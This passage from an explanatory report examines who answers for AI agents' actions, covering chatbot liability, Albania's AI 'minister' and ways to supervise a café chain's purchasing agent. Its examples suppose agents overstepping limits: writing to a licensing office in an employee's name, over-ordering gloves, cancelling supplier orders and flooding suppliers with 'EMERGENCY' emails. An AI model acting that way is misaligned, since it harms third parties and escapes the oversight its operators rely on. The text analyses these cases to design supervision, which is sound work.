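Much would depend on what "unintended" means. If an agent writes to a licensing office in the name of a real employee, few people would say either the developer or the café intended it. An order for 3,000 gloves is also unintended in a sense, but it would not clearly count as an action against a third party, because the café pays the supplier. A sensible law would probably let the victim claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost, since an outsider can rarely tell whether the model or its instructions caused the problem.

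Liability can work without a human decision-maker. Moffatt did not have to find an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer, and a company that expects to pay for its software's wrong answers has a reason to test it. That may be enough for a customer who has lost a few hundred dollars.

Liability is less useful to people who want an explanation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt got his money without anyone finding out why the answer was wrong. Liability also doesn't help much with small losses. A supplier who spends forty minutes sorting out "EMERGENCY" emails will not sue, although a thousand agents that each waste forty minutes a day would together take up more than 600 hours of other businesses' time. A worker who loses her job wants somebody to reconsider the dismissal while she can still go back.

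### Machines in formal office

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. But the official decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human is still accountable to parliament for the role.

The arrangement is attractive because software does not take bribes. But a company that loses a contract needs to know why its bid scored badly, and Rama is unlikely to know. The people who choose the scoring criteria and maintain the system can also favour a bidder, and the public may watch them less closely if it believes a machine made the decision.

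Company law generally keeps the top positions for people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. These rules ensure that there is somebody to sue, disqualify or question, but a board can comply without deciding anything itself, by following an agent's advice on every item. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market, even though the agent there may call itself the owner.

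### Three ways to supervise one purchasing agent

Suppose a company owns ten cafés and uses an agent to buy their supplies. The agent places 400 orders a week, worth £39,000 in total. Of these, 380 are small and average £50, while the other 20 are for equipment or bulk stock and average £1,000. The company could have a human approve every order, have a human approve only those above £500, or let the agent buy freely and make a named manager answerable for the results.

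| | Approve every order | Approve orders above £500 | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time each week | 13 hours 20 minutes, at 2 minutes an order | 5 hours, at 15 minutes an order | Perhaps an hour or two with the accounts |
| Share of spending checked in advance | All of it | 51 per cent | None |
| A mistaken £5,000 oven | A human sees it before payment | A human sees it before payment | The owner sees it afterwards |
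| A £45 box of gloves for every café, every day | A human sees 70 harmless-looking orders | No human sees it | The owner sees a bill for £3,150 |

#### Approval of every order

The best argument for having a person approve everything is that nobody knows in advance which mistakes a new agent will make. The second version of Project Vend worked this way, which was sensible for a shop with a few sales a day. The company also learns from each mistake before the mistake costs any money. During the first month, ten cafés could probably spare someone for 13 hours a week.

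As the agent gets better, the approver checks its orders less carefully. If 396 of the 400 orders are fine, the approver will spend most of those 13 hours agreeing, and will soon take ten seconds an order instead of two minutes. The whole job then takes 67 minutes, which looks like an improvement in productivity. The approver also sees only one order at a time, and a single box of gloves looks reasonable. A stock report would reveal the surplus much sooner than 70 separate approvals would. When the company discovers the surplus, its records will show that the approver approved every box.

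#### Approval above a threshold

A spending threshold lets the approver concentrate on the largest orders. The approver sees only 5 per cent of orders, which make up about half of the spending, and so has time to ring a supplier or ask a café whether it needs an oven. Andon Labs uses a version of this, approving only significant purchases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach called "bounded autonomy", in which the company defines in advance what the agent may do alone and saves human attention for the rest.

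But a threshold in pounds catches only one kind of important decision. Each glove order stays below it, yet the orders add up to more than £160,000 a year if nobody reads the accounts. An email to a licensing office costs nothing but could lose a café its licence. The company can fix the first problem with a weekly limit for each product, which software can enforce without a human. The second requires a list of actions that always need human approval whatever they cost, such as hiring, signing a contract or writing to an official.

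#### A named owner

Companies already run most of their purchasing by making someone answerable for the results. A manager has to explain why the milk bill doubled, but the finance director doesn't approve each order. Applied to an agent, this arrangement gives the incentive for good results to the person who can change the agent's instructions, rather than to a junior approver who can only accept or reject its proposals. It also keeps more of the agent's speed than the other two arrangements do. Experiments by Skitka and colleagues offer some support, since students took more care when they had to answer for their overall performance.

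However, the owner learns about mistakes late and may never hear about those that cost the company nothing. For example, if the agent cancels orders at the last minute and a small bakery has to throw away 200 rolls, the cafés' accounts may still look excellent. Naming the operations manager as the accountable person also doesn't help if head office chose the agent, forbade any changes to it and set a savings target, because the manager then takes the blame for an agent they don't control.

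For routine supplies, the company would do best to combine a named owner with an approval threshold, weekly limits and a short list of actions that always need approval. It should require approval for every purchase only at the start or after a major change to the agent, and stop once the agent makes too few mistakes to keep the approver alert. A person should review every decision to hire or dismiss someone, because these decisions are rare enough to review properly and do too much damage when they are wrong.

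The owner also needs to be able to switch the agent off, which depends partly on whether the staff can take over its work. If an agent orders the bread for ten cafés and nobody on the staff has ordered any for two years, the manager may leave a faulty agent running because there is no other way to open the cafés the next morning.
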